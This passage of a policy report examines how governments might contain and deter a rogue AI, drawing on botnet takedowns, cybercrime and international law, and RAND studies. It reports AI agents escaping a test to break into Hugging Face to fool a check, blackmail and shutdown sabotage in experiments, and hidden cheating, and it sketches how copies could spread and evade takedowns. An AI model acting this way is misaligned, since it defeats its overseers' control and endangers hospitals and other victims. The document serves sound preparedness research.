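| Authority | Voluntary cooperation and the registries' own contracts | An American civil court order, and other countries' own laws | Each country's own criminal law |
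| What they took | The domain names that the worm would contact | The network's communications, domain names and some servers | Several hundred servers |
| Machines infected | Roughly 5 to 13 million | 500,000 to 1 million | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 |
| What remained | About 1 million after six years | 69 percent after six weeks | Few, after police triggered its removal in April 2021 |

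The figures for infected machines are estimates because investigators mostly count internet addresses, which several computers can share. There seems to be no reliable public count of the computers that still had Emotet after the police operation to remove it.

### Conficker, the worm without a master

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. Each day the worm generated 250 domain names and checked them for instructions, so its creators only had to register one of those names to take command of millions of computers.

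Researchers worked out the formula Conficker used to generate domain names, so they knew every name in advance. The group that became the Conficker Working Group began to register or block the names before the worm's creators could register them. The creators responded in March 2009 with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 national and general domains such as .com. The group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to help, and it largely succeeded, although no court or treaty required the registries to do so.

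Conficker's creators still got one update through on 7 April by passing it from one infected machine to another. It installed a program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. The creators then fell silent, and no court has convicted anyone of writing Conficker. Older versions kept spreading for years with apparently nobody in charge, which makes Conficker the closest precedent for a rogue AI without an operator.

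The group kept the worm from receiving commands, but it could not remove the worm from infected computers. It passed the addresses of those computers to internet providers, which had little reason to spend money on customers who had noticed nothing wrong. In 2015, Hadi Asghari and two colleagues found that national centers set up to fight botnets had made no visible difference to the clean-up. The worm mostly disappeared as owners updated or replaced their computers.

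The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, because a capable AI agent does not need orders. Conficker could not plan or adapt, and it did little harm without orders, so cutting it off from its authors was nearly as good as removing it. Blocking an AI agent's communications might stop its copies from coordinating with each other, but each copy could carry on alone. Defenders also could not work out an agent's next move from a formula, as they could with Conficker.

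In one way AI would be easier to contain, because Conficker could live on any neglected office computer and a leading model could not.

### Gameover Zeus, a network without a central server

Gameover Zeus, a network of infected computers, stole banking passwords and caused losses of more than $100 million. It also spread CryptoLocker, an early ransomware program that locked people's files until they paid. Police could not shut the network down by seizing a central server, because the infected computers passed instructions to one another. Each computer kept a list of others to contact. If those contacts failed, it tried a set of 1,000 domain names that changed every week.

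Researchers found that they could send the computers false lists, so that each one would connect only to servers the investigators controlled. They had to do this everywhere at once while also blocking the backup names, or the operators could have sent out a repair. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorized the FBI to redirect the traffic, and Ukrainian police had already seized and copied servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. The operation began on 30 May 2014, and the criminals lost control within days.

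Six weeks later the Justice Department told the court that nearly all the active machines were free of the criminals' control, but that the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 percent. By then someone had released a new version without the peer-to-peer design. The United States charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running the network and later offered a $3 million reward, still uncollected, for information leading to his arrest.

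### Emotet, back within a year

The Emotet malware spread through e-mail attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware groups. German police began investigating in August 2018, and they and their partners abroad spent more than two years mapping Emotet's servers. In the last week of January 2021, police in each country seized the servers on their own territory, and Ukrainian officers arrested two suspected operators.

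Investigators then used the captured servers to send the infected computers a new file, which cut Emotet's link to the criminals and was set to delete the program on 25 April. This solved the problem that the Conficker group could not, but it meant police were changing software on computers in countries that may not have agreed to it.

Emotet reappeared on 14 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers that TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022 researchers at Lumen, an American network company, had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. That was far below the old total, so the operation had done lasting damage. But some people who knew how to run Emotet were still free, the program still existed, and other criminals had a commercial interest in its return.

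### Where ransomware groups are safe

Bogachev's case is typical. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and the country's police have rarely pursued hackers who avoid Russian victims. Some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if the language is Russian.

Russia can act against cybercriminals when it wants to. In May 2021 the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel on the American East Coast, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to stop such groups. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of another group, REvil, at the request of the United States. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation mostly ended. Russian courts sentenced eight of the men for crimes involving stolen payment cards, but released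 four of them because they had already served their time.

Western governments have therefore tried to make the business less profitable. In December 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on Evil Corp, a Russian group, which made it risky for American victims to pay a ransom. The group kept attacking but repeatedly changed the name of its ransomware so that victims would not know whom they were paying. Sanctions seem to have worked better when combined with a takedown. In February 2024 British, American and other police seized 34 servers from LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and in May they named and sanctioned its leader. LockBit had a new website within a week, but British police said the number of criminals working with it fell from 194 to 69.

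The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States started in 2021 with about 30 countries, had 68 members by late 2024. Members share information about attacks and digital wallets and help each other investigate. In 2023 most of them declared that their national governments should not pay ransoms, but the declaration does not bind companies, which pay most of the money. Russia and China are not members, so the initiative can do little about ransomware gangs in Russia, their main haven.

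Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Sanctions and police operations probably contributed to the drop, but so did better backups, and nobody has separated the effects.

For rogue AI, the more useful precedent may be the sanctions on companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company of this kind, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. A company like that would be an obvious place for an AI with money but no identity papers to rent servers. Sanctions could put pressure on the company's owners, who, unlike the AI, have bank accounts and want to travel.

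### Whether a hacking law covers an AI's break-in

The Budapest Convention requires states to outlaw access to a computer without right "when committed intentionally" (Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*). OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face without permission, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended it. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, expects finding such a person to be difficult under Australia's criminal code if an AI acts by itself or outside its limits. Some states have narrowed the offense further. Azerbaijan's reservation to the UN convention makes access a crime only if someone gets past security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose.

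An AI agent's own aims cannot substitute for a person's criminal intent. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) explains that under the statute of the International Criminal Court, AI counts only as a tool that people use. National hacking laws treat it in much the same way, although many can also punish companies.

Courts have dealt before with a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had planned and brought down thousands of computers. He argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorized access, and the law did not require him to intend the harm. Courts could reject the same defense from a criminal who sent an AI agent to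 rob a company if the agent also wrecked the company's systems. But Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff apparently did not mean their agents to leave the test.

Charging the company does not easily solve this. Under the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit an offense for its benefit, but that someone must be a natural person, not an AI agent. With a small change in wording, states could amend their laws to treat an agent's act like an employee's. This would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents. It could also criminalize a safety test that went wrong despite reasonable precautions, so lawmakers would probably want to require recklessness.

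Intent also affects what the police can do, because the powers in the Budapest Convention serve specific criminal investigations. This is no obstacle at first, when investigators do not know whether a person was behind the attack and Hugging Face could report a crime in good faith. But once the evidence shows that no human directed the agents, a foreign government could reply that there is no offense to investigate, possibly just when investigators need its help to find the remaining copies.

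The convention's parties have asked a working group to report in October 2026 on whether criminal law covers offenses "committed against and by means of AI systems" (Cybercrime Convention Committee, *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference*, 2026). The phrase "by means of" fits a person who uses an AI as a tool much better than an AI that nobody is using. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) makes the same criticism of cybersecurity rules in general, which assume human adversaries and identifiable operators.

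### Police work against an AI's servers

If a company owns the AI agent, police could mainly obtain evidence. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, so Australian police could have asked for OpenAI's logs to be preserved as soon as they knew of the Medicare breach, provided they could cite a suspected offense. The company could also hand over its records voluntarily, which would be much faster than legal assistance. Police would not need a takedown, because OpenAI could stop its own agents.

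The 24/7 network is better suited to a copy that runs without an operator. Preservation requests could secure the rental records and logs of each server the copy had used, and police could follow it from one host to the next. Each new country would require another request, so police would do better to write to many countries at once and ask each to open its own investigation. Some of those countries would be outside the network, and a request to Chinese police would have to go through Interpol or a bilateral channel.

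China's draft for the UN protocol would make some service providers liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Extending that standard to hosting could make a cloud company liable for unknowingly renting servers to the copy, but it would also encourage companies to drop any customer whom a government disliked.

Police would need to combine two methods that worked on botnets to stop AI copies that could sustain themselves. They would map the servers secretly, as they did with Emotet, and cut off all the copies at the same time, as they did with Gameover Zeus. The German police had more than two years to prepare for the Emotet takedown. Criminals who noticed the search would have needed time to rebuild, but an AI that learned of the plan could move to other servers before the agreed day.

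Taking down a self-sustaining AI would also require a much higher standard of success. A takedown that removes 90 percent of a botnet is a good result, because the criminals lose income and partners and may give up. If an AI lost 90 percent of its copies and the survivors doubled every week, it would be back to its old size in less than a month. Police could use that time to fix the flaws it had used and warn the companies it rented from, but they would need to have the next round of seizures ready before the AI recovered.

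## Shutting down an AI that runs on another state's territory

Seizing all of an AI's servers at once takes the help of every government that hosts one. If a host refuses or does not answer in time, the states under attack have to decide how far to intrude on its territory. There are five broad options, and each intrudes more than the one before:

1. The AI's owner switches it off.
2. The host state orders the shutdown.
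3. The host state invites foreign experts to help.
4. Another state acts remotely without the host's consent.
5. One or more states take measures that affect computers worldwide.

### What owners and host states can do at home

An owner can usually stop its own AI faster than any government could, if it has prepared. In October 2026, the American agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and the security of civilian networks (CISA) published advice on how to prepare. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers any "control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, which does not require anyone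 to have been hurt. The document advises companies to be ready to shut the agents down, preserve the evidence, notify the government, and check that their containment works before they restart anything, but companies face no penalty for ignoring this advice.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop a model and cut off its users after an incident. Companies would have to maintain the ability to do this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm the shutdown, which officials could verify by inspection. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying the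 order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers incidents in which an AI sabotages a shutdown, hides something from a monitoring system, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, kills at least ten people, or does $100 million in damage. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of that kind and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that this exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company would have a reasonable defense. The October advice does cover tests, but it is not binding.

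The bill would also do little about a copy without an operator. An order under the bill can go only to a company that offers the AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Nobody offers an escaped copy to customers, so officials would probably need an ordinary court order against the cloud company that hosts it.

An American shutdown order could also do harm abroad, for example to a Canadian hospital that relies on the model and would lose it too. The bill would require the company to warn its users as far as practicable and the department to consider requiring a fallback to an earlier version, but it does not mention consulting foreign governments. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

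China has planned for an AI escape mostly in general terms. Its cyberspace regulator warned in 2024 that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor. None of the measures the article describes gives a named official the power to order a shutdown. The Chinese government hardly needs a new power, because its cybersecurity law already lets it restrict communications across a region in an emergency. After riots in 2009, the government cut off most of Xinjiang, in the far west, from the internet for about ten months.

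Knowing when to use such powers may be harder than obtaining them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' own safety frameworks did not agree on one either. The report recommends that:

- governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it;
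- governments track compute, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers;
- developers write escalation plans, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

The Kill Switch Act would provide thresholds, but waiting for ten deaths means starting late. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Even a company that had rehearsed well might then be unable to stop it.

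### Help at the host's invitation

A host state's consent makes foreign help lawful, as it did for the navies in Somali waters. Albania offers a working model for computer networks. After Iranian hackers attacked its government systems in 2022, it invited a team from US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, to search its networks alongside Albanian staff.

Permission has to come from the government, since a data center's owner cannot waive the state's rights. That permission covers only what the government agreed to. In the 1990s, Uganda had Congo's consent to keep troops in eastern Congo. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that this consent had limits and that Congo had withdrawn it by August 1998, so the troops' presence after that was unlawful. Similarly, if Albania invited a team to clean one ministry's servers, the team could not follow an AI into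 a bank's systems without asking again. To avoid that delay, a government could consent in advance to the removal of any file with a particular hash.

Albania is a small NATO member with little to hide from the United States. A government that fears spying could have its own engineers inspect the foreign experts' software, then run it itself without letting the experts in.

### Whether remote action breaks the law

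In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled Retadup, a program that had infected more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. When an infected computer connected to the server for instructions, the server sent a command that made the program delete itself. France does not appear to have asked permission from the governments of all the countries involved, and none is known to have protested.

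States disagree about whether such an operation is illegal. Less than two weeks after the police announced their success, the French defence ministry stated that a foreign government's unauthorized entry into French systems may violate France's sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, saying that any such entry is unlawful. Britain has said since 2018 that international law contains no specific rule against it, unless the operation amounts to the use of force or coercive interference in another state's affairs. A state might therefore need no justification for deleting a copy of an AI from a rented server under the British view, but it usually would under the French and African Union views.

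A victim state can block traffic from the server at its own border, cancel the passwords the AI stole and freeze any accounts the AI uses in the state's banks, all without entering the host's territory. Before accepting any excuse for going further, lawyers would ask whether the state had tried these steps.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has wronged it. An AI without an operator does not act for the host, so the host's wrong would normally be failing to exercise due diligence after it learned of the attack. The United States would have difficulty making this argument because it has said that it sees no general duty of due diligence for computer networks. Without such a duty, a host that ignores a warning may have done nothing that justifies a countermeasure.

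Countermeasures must also be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of force. The victim should first ask the host to act, and should normally announce its plans, though it may skip this in an emergency. Suspending the copy and keeping its files would meet these conditions better than wiping the server. Some lawyers would doubt that removing the AI counts as a countermeasure at all, because countermeasures are supposed to press the other state into meeting its obligations, and here the victim does what the host was obliged to do.

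A state can plead necessity even if the host has done nothing wrong, so the plea fits cases where the host is merely slow to act. The state may plead it if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the host. It cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger.

The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Hungary cited danger to the environment when it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube. The World Court rejected this justification in 1997 because the danger was uncertain rather than imminent and Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

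An AI that is about to cut the power to intensive care wards would meet the test of grave danger. The condition that there be no other way is harder to meet, because the hospital might be able to disconnect from the internet. If the AI came from an American laboratory, the host could also argue that weak American regulation had contributed to the danger, though the contribution would probably have to be substantial for that argument to succeed. A state that pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage it causes.

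### Self-defence and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Self-defence is almost certainly the only one of the three grounds that can justify bombing a data center, but it requires an armed attack. In the *Nicaragua* case, the World Court reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. Most governments that have published a view accept that a computer attack could qualify if its effects resembled those of a military attack, for example by killing many people. Stealing data or disrupting a hospital's appointments would not qualify.

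It is unclear whether an AI that nobody directs can commit an armed attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter does not say who the attacker must be. But in 2003, when the International Court of Justice considered American claims about missiles and mines in the Persian Gulf, it asked whether Iran had specifically aimed them at the United States. An AI that blacked out a city while stealing computing time might not have aimed the harm at anyone.

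Even if there has been an armed attack, the host state may have had no part in it. The United States faced this problem in September 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Iraq had asked for help against attacks from across the border, but Syria had not consented to the bombing. The United States told the Security Council that a state may defend itself in another country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to prevent such attacks from its territory. Turkey, Canada and Australia made similar arguments. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that Islamic State held territory that Syria did not effectively control.

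Syria replied that it was fighting the group itself, and Russia objected to strikes without Syria's consent. In 2015 the Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures", in compliance with international law, in the area that Islamic State held. It did not authorize force under Chapter VII. Supporters of the doctrine argue that a state under attack cannot be expected to wait for a government that will not or cannot act. Critics answer that the state using force decides for itself which governments are unwilling, and that only strong states can use the doctrine. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, opposes reinterpreting Article 51.

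The doctrine also fits a rogue AI badly for a practical reason. A functioning government can have a server unplugged within hours if it is convinced of the need, whereas Syria could not have removed Islamic State from the city of Raqqa in a day. A host state would therefore seldom be "unable" to act for long, and a dispute over whether it was "unwilling" would often depend on whether it believed the evidence.

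| Ground | Must the host have done wrong? | Must there be an armed attack? | Could it justify force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Yes | No | No |
| Necessity | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Self-defence, narrow view | Yes, the attack must be the host's own | Yes | Yes |
| Self-defence, "unwilling or unable" | No, inability is enough | Yes | Yes |

A government would rarely need to claim self-defence to delete one copy of an AI from one server, because deletion involves no force. The claim would matter if the government wanted to destroy buildings or power lines.

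### A scale for containment

Legal grounds do not tell a government how drastic its response should be. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of containment:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single data center, for example through closer monitoring, isolating one system or an automatic off switch.
- **Class 1** shuts down groups of data centers or parts of the network, in one country or several.
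- **Class 2** shuts down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area, and accepts catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

A government should move to a higher class of containment only when the AI is doing about as much damage as that containment would do. Gruetzemacher also separates accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from an AI that deliberately resists control. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a falling stock exchange, suit accidents. Against an AI that resists, officials should authorize each step separately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the AI might hide dormant copies on people's phones and laptops and restart when the controls end.

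The rule of proportion is sensible, but an official in a crisis would have to guess at damage that had not happened yet. It may also be hard to tell early on whether an AI is resisting or malfunctioning, and the framework does not explain how to do so. A bigger problem for action abroad is that the classes measure damage to infrastructure regardless of whose it is. Disabling a single data center is Class 0 even if it belongs to a nuclear power that has refused permission. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the scheme leaves out geopolitics, and that no country could manage a major incident without either cooperating with other states or violating their sovereignty.

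### RAND's three worldwide options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers the extreme case of an AI that is spreading around the world and imminently threatens human well-being and the survival of the American government. It examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics on the ground. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialized AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it.

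| Option | What would have to be true | Likely effect on the AI | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | The pulses damage enough equipment, there are enough weapons, the AI suffers more than people do, and no nuclear power retaliates | Highly uncertain, as buildings shield equipment | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Washington can control many organizations at once, some of them foreign, and the AI cannot find other routes | Slows its spread and coordination but does not remove it | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other services |
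| Specialized AI | The programs can beat the rogue AI and stay under human control | Speculative, but relatively more promising | Less direct damage, but a second AI might escape control |

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. An electromagnetic pulse with global effect would probably take hundreds of nuclear explosions, which would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless they had convincing warning. After an internet shutdown, people would have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet. A specialized AI might be too weak to win because of the restrictions that keep it under control, although it could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could.

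The Welchia worm of 2003 supports the worry about using specialized AI to hunt a rogue AI. Welchia deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Blaster used. It was simple and apparently well meant, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, and it later got into the US State Department's network and interrupted visa checks. A hunting AI would also have to enter computers in every country the rogue AI had reached, which would raise the question of consent in all of them at once.

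Vermeer's paper is a preliminary analysis rather than a test, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center. Vermeer thinks these would be preferable wherever officials can identify specific targets. The paper's main practical recommendation is to plan with other countries beforehand, so that nobody has to choose between the three options in a hurry. Gruetzemacher reaches similar conclusions but peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so this support is not fully independent. Gruetzemacher differs on timing and would use specialized AI mainly to clean up after containment, because such AI does not immediately cut off the power and computers that a rogue AI needs.

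### One AI in three countries

Suppose a copy of an American company's model has escaped and is disrupting hospitals in the United States. It runs on rented servers in the Netherlands, China and a small island state. If one server stops, the model uses the others to rent a replacement. The US government sends all three governments the hash of the model file, the server addresses and the hospitals' logs, and asks them to isolate the servers at noon the next day.

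The Dutch government agrees, and its police get a court order that afternoon. The only difficulty is that the police would have to wait until noon to avoid warning the other copies, and until then the attack would continue from Dutch soil with the government's knowledge. Ministers would want the United States to request the delay in writing.

The island's government also wants to help, but it has only two cybersecurity specialists and the hosting company is not answering the phone. By eleven o'clock nothing has happened. The government is making a reasonable effort, so the United States cannot lawfully take countermeasures. A minister could still consent by telephone to an American operation on that one server, and American officials should keep calling. If nobody answers and patients are in immediate danger, necessity is the best remaining legal argument. The Americans would isolate only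 that server, leave its files intact, tell the government immediately and offer to pay for any damage. The island might protest, but the dispute would probably end with an apology or a payment.

China replies that the logs could be forged and that the server shares a network with a state research institute. It promises to investigate but will not let foreigners in. China may be telling the truth about the institute, but American officials suspect that it wants time to copy the model's weights. Noon passes, and the AI on the Chinese server rents two more servers to replace the ones that have stopped.

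The United States now has an arguable case for countermeasures, though its own position on due diligence weakens that case. Suppose it sends its military hackers into the Chinese server. Chinese defenders detect them next door to a state institute and cannot tell whether they have come for the AI, to steal secrets or to prepare sabotage. Escalation begins here, before either state has used force. China considers the intrusion illegal and responds with its own, perhaps into an American cloud company. Meanwhile, the AI moves to another Chinese data center, and the Americans have to decide whether to follow it.

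If other states cut power to a data center in China by damaging equipment, they would probably be using force. If people died as a result, China could call it an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The response would still be Class 0 on Gruetzemacher's scale.

Washington has less dangerous options at noon. It can block traffic from the Chinese server to American hospitals, although the AI may find a way around the block. It can also use the new incident channel to explain what it knows before doing anything else. Or it could propose that Chinese engineers disconnect the server while experts from a country both sides trust confirm that the attack has stopped. China would then probably keep a copy of the weights. That would be a serious commercial and military loss for the United States, but less serious than a conflict with China, and the United States may already have suffered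 it when the model escaped.

The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. If a Chinese model escaped to a server in Virginia and attacked hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing could claim the same right to enter American networks that Washington had claimed in China.

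## Deterring an adversary that cannot be jailed or frightened

Stopping an AI that has already spread may mean entering other states' networks and risking conflict with them, so governments would much rather it never attacked. Deterrence tries to make an adversary decide against attacking. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, such as prison or bombing, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Both work only if the adversary's choices depend at least roughly on what it stands to gain or lose. This may be true even of an AI with no body and no fear of prison, because a system that consistently pursues a goal has reason to avoid actions that won't achieve it.

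### A model of the decision to attack

Suppose an adversary attacks only if it expects to gain more from attacking than from holding back:

(1 − d)V − c − pH > R

V is what a successful attack is worth to the adversary, d is the chance that defences stop it, and c is the cost of trying. The chance of punishment is p, and H is the harm of that punishment as the adversary values it. R is what the adversary gets if it refrains from attacking. In each row below, V is 100, c is 5 and p is 0.4.

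| Adversary | d | H | R | Value of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who fears prison | 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 80 − 5 − 80 = −5 | Holds back |
| An AI indifferent to punishment | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 80 − 5 = 75 | Attacks |
| The same AI, facing better defences | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Holds back |
| The same AI, with more to gain from restraint | 0.2 | 0 | 80 | 80 − 5 = 75 | Holds back |

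The numbers are invented to illustrate that an adversary can be indifferent to punishment and still hold back. Governments can also combine the last two methods. Raising R from 10 to 40, for example, reduces the share of attacks that defences have to stop from 85 percent to 55 percent.

The third row makes the defences look more effective than they are, because an AI can try again. If it loses only 5 per attempt, it can keep attacking until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts on average when defences stop nine in ten. Its average net gain is then 50 (100 minus 50), well above the 10 it would get by restraint. Defences would have to stop about 95 percent of attempts to make restraint the better choice. Doubling the loss per attempt would also work, for example if every failed attack exposed a server that the AI then lost.

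### What governments learned about deterring terrorists

After the attacks of September 2001, many officials and scholars doubted that anyone could deter terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) sorts these doubts into three claims: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and they have no "return address" at which a state could strike back. Similar doubts could apply to an AI running on rented servers.

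The Pentagon's research agency asked for a study of what al-Qaida's members valued and how the United States could threaten those things. In the resulting study, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) concluded that deterrence was "both too limiting and too naive" for this purpose. One difficulty was that al-Qaida knew the United States meant to destroy it, so it had little to gain from restraint. But al-Qaida was a network of leaders, financiers, recruiters and foot soldiers, who wanted different things and could be influenced in different ways.

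Denial can work even on committed attackers. Davis and Jenkins report that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, because a recruit who is willing to die in a spectacular attack may not want to die in a failed one. Protection can also push attackers toward other targets. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but led to more hostage-taking of other kinds. Trager and Zagorcheva would count this as a partial success, since attackers who settle for less valuable targets gain less.

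Financiers and other supporters are often easier to deter than the attackers, because they have comfortable lives to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening them early in a plot, when success is still uncertain. If a supporter values a successful attack at 100 and it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, helping is worth 10 to them, and an expected penalty of 11 is enough to deter them. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the expected penalty has to be about eight times as large.

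Threatening governments that support terrorists has had mixed results. After years of sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, and in 2003 it gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001 even when the United States was about to attack. Trager and Zagorcheva stress that a deterrent threat includes an offer to leave the adversary alone if it complies. NATO made such offers less credible in 2011 by helping rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

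Trager and Zagorcheva's most distinctive proposal is to threaten the cause terrorists are fighting for, since someone who would die for a goal may hold back to protect it. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for self-rule in the southern Philippines, on condition that it did not help al-Qaida. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leader became head of a new autonomous government in 2019. But in January 2015, 44 police commandos died fighting the MILF and other armed groups during a raid to find a wanted Malaysian bomb-maker who was living near MILF territory.

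Another of their examples, a 1996 agreement between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, has held up less well. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva thought this had generally limited the conflict, but a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and a month of war followed.

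Statistical studies give some support to rewarding restraint. Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found in 2012 that Israel's conciliatory measures toward Palestinians between 1987 and 2004 generally preceded a fall in attacks, whereas repressive measures had no clear effect or preceded a rise. In a 2009 study of six British measures in Northern Ireland, Gary LaFree and two colleagues found that only one, a large military operation in 1972, clearly reduced attacks. Neither study proves cause and effect, because governments may choose harsh measures when they already expect more violence.

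Trager and Zagorcheva accept that threats will not deter a highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's. Such a group may wait and prepare a larger attack while the state grows complacent. Likewise, a rogue AI copy that is quietly gathering servers may look the same as one that a threat has deterred.

### What an AI might have to lose

An AI can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running and has money and computers. It may therefore protect its operation and resources without valuing them for their own sake, and a threat to them would matter to it only as far as it endangered the goal.

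| What the AI may want | Possible threat | Main weakness | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | Undo its work or put the goal out of reach | Officials may not know the goal | The AI hides its goal or hurries to reach it |
| Continued operation | Delete every copy | Governments want to delete it anyway | It makes more copies and hides them |
| Money and compute | Freeze accounts and cut off servers | Many states and companies have to help | It steals what it can no longer buy |

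Threatening an AI's goal looks most promising when people know what that goal is. OpenAI's agents wanted to pass a test, so the company could have told them that it would count any pass after a break-in as a failure. But the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check they expected, so the prospect of getting caught gave them a reason to attack. Such a threat therefore needs a check that the AI cannot reach.

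A threat to delete every copy of an AI would matter to it, but a government that could find all the copies would probably delete them at once rather than threaten to. So the AI would have no reason to think that restraint would save it.

A credible promise may be harder to make than a credible threat. If the United States offered to preserve an AI that surrendered, the AI would have to believe that the next American president, the Chinese government and the AI's former owner would all honor the offer. It would also have to know about the offer. Hackers can learn from news reports about other hackers who went to prison, but a trained model would learn what happened to another copy only if someone included the story in its training or it came across the story while working.

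### How AI systems have responded to threats

Experiments in 2025 showed that the prospect of being shut down can provoke an AI to resist. Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional office, where they read that a manager planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them tried to blackmail him, and instructions not to do so made the blackmail less common but did not stop it. In tests by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown took priority. Some of the resistance may therefore come from confusion about instructions rather than a drive to survive.

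Penalizing a model during training can teach it to hide misconduct. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

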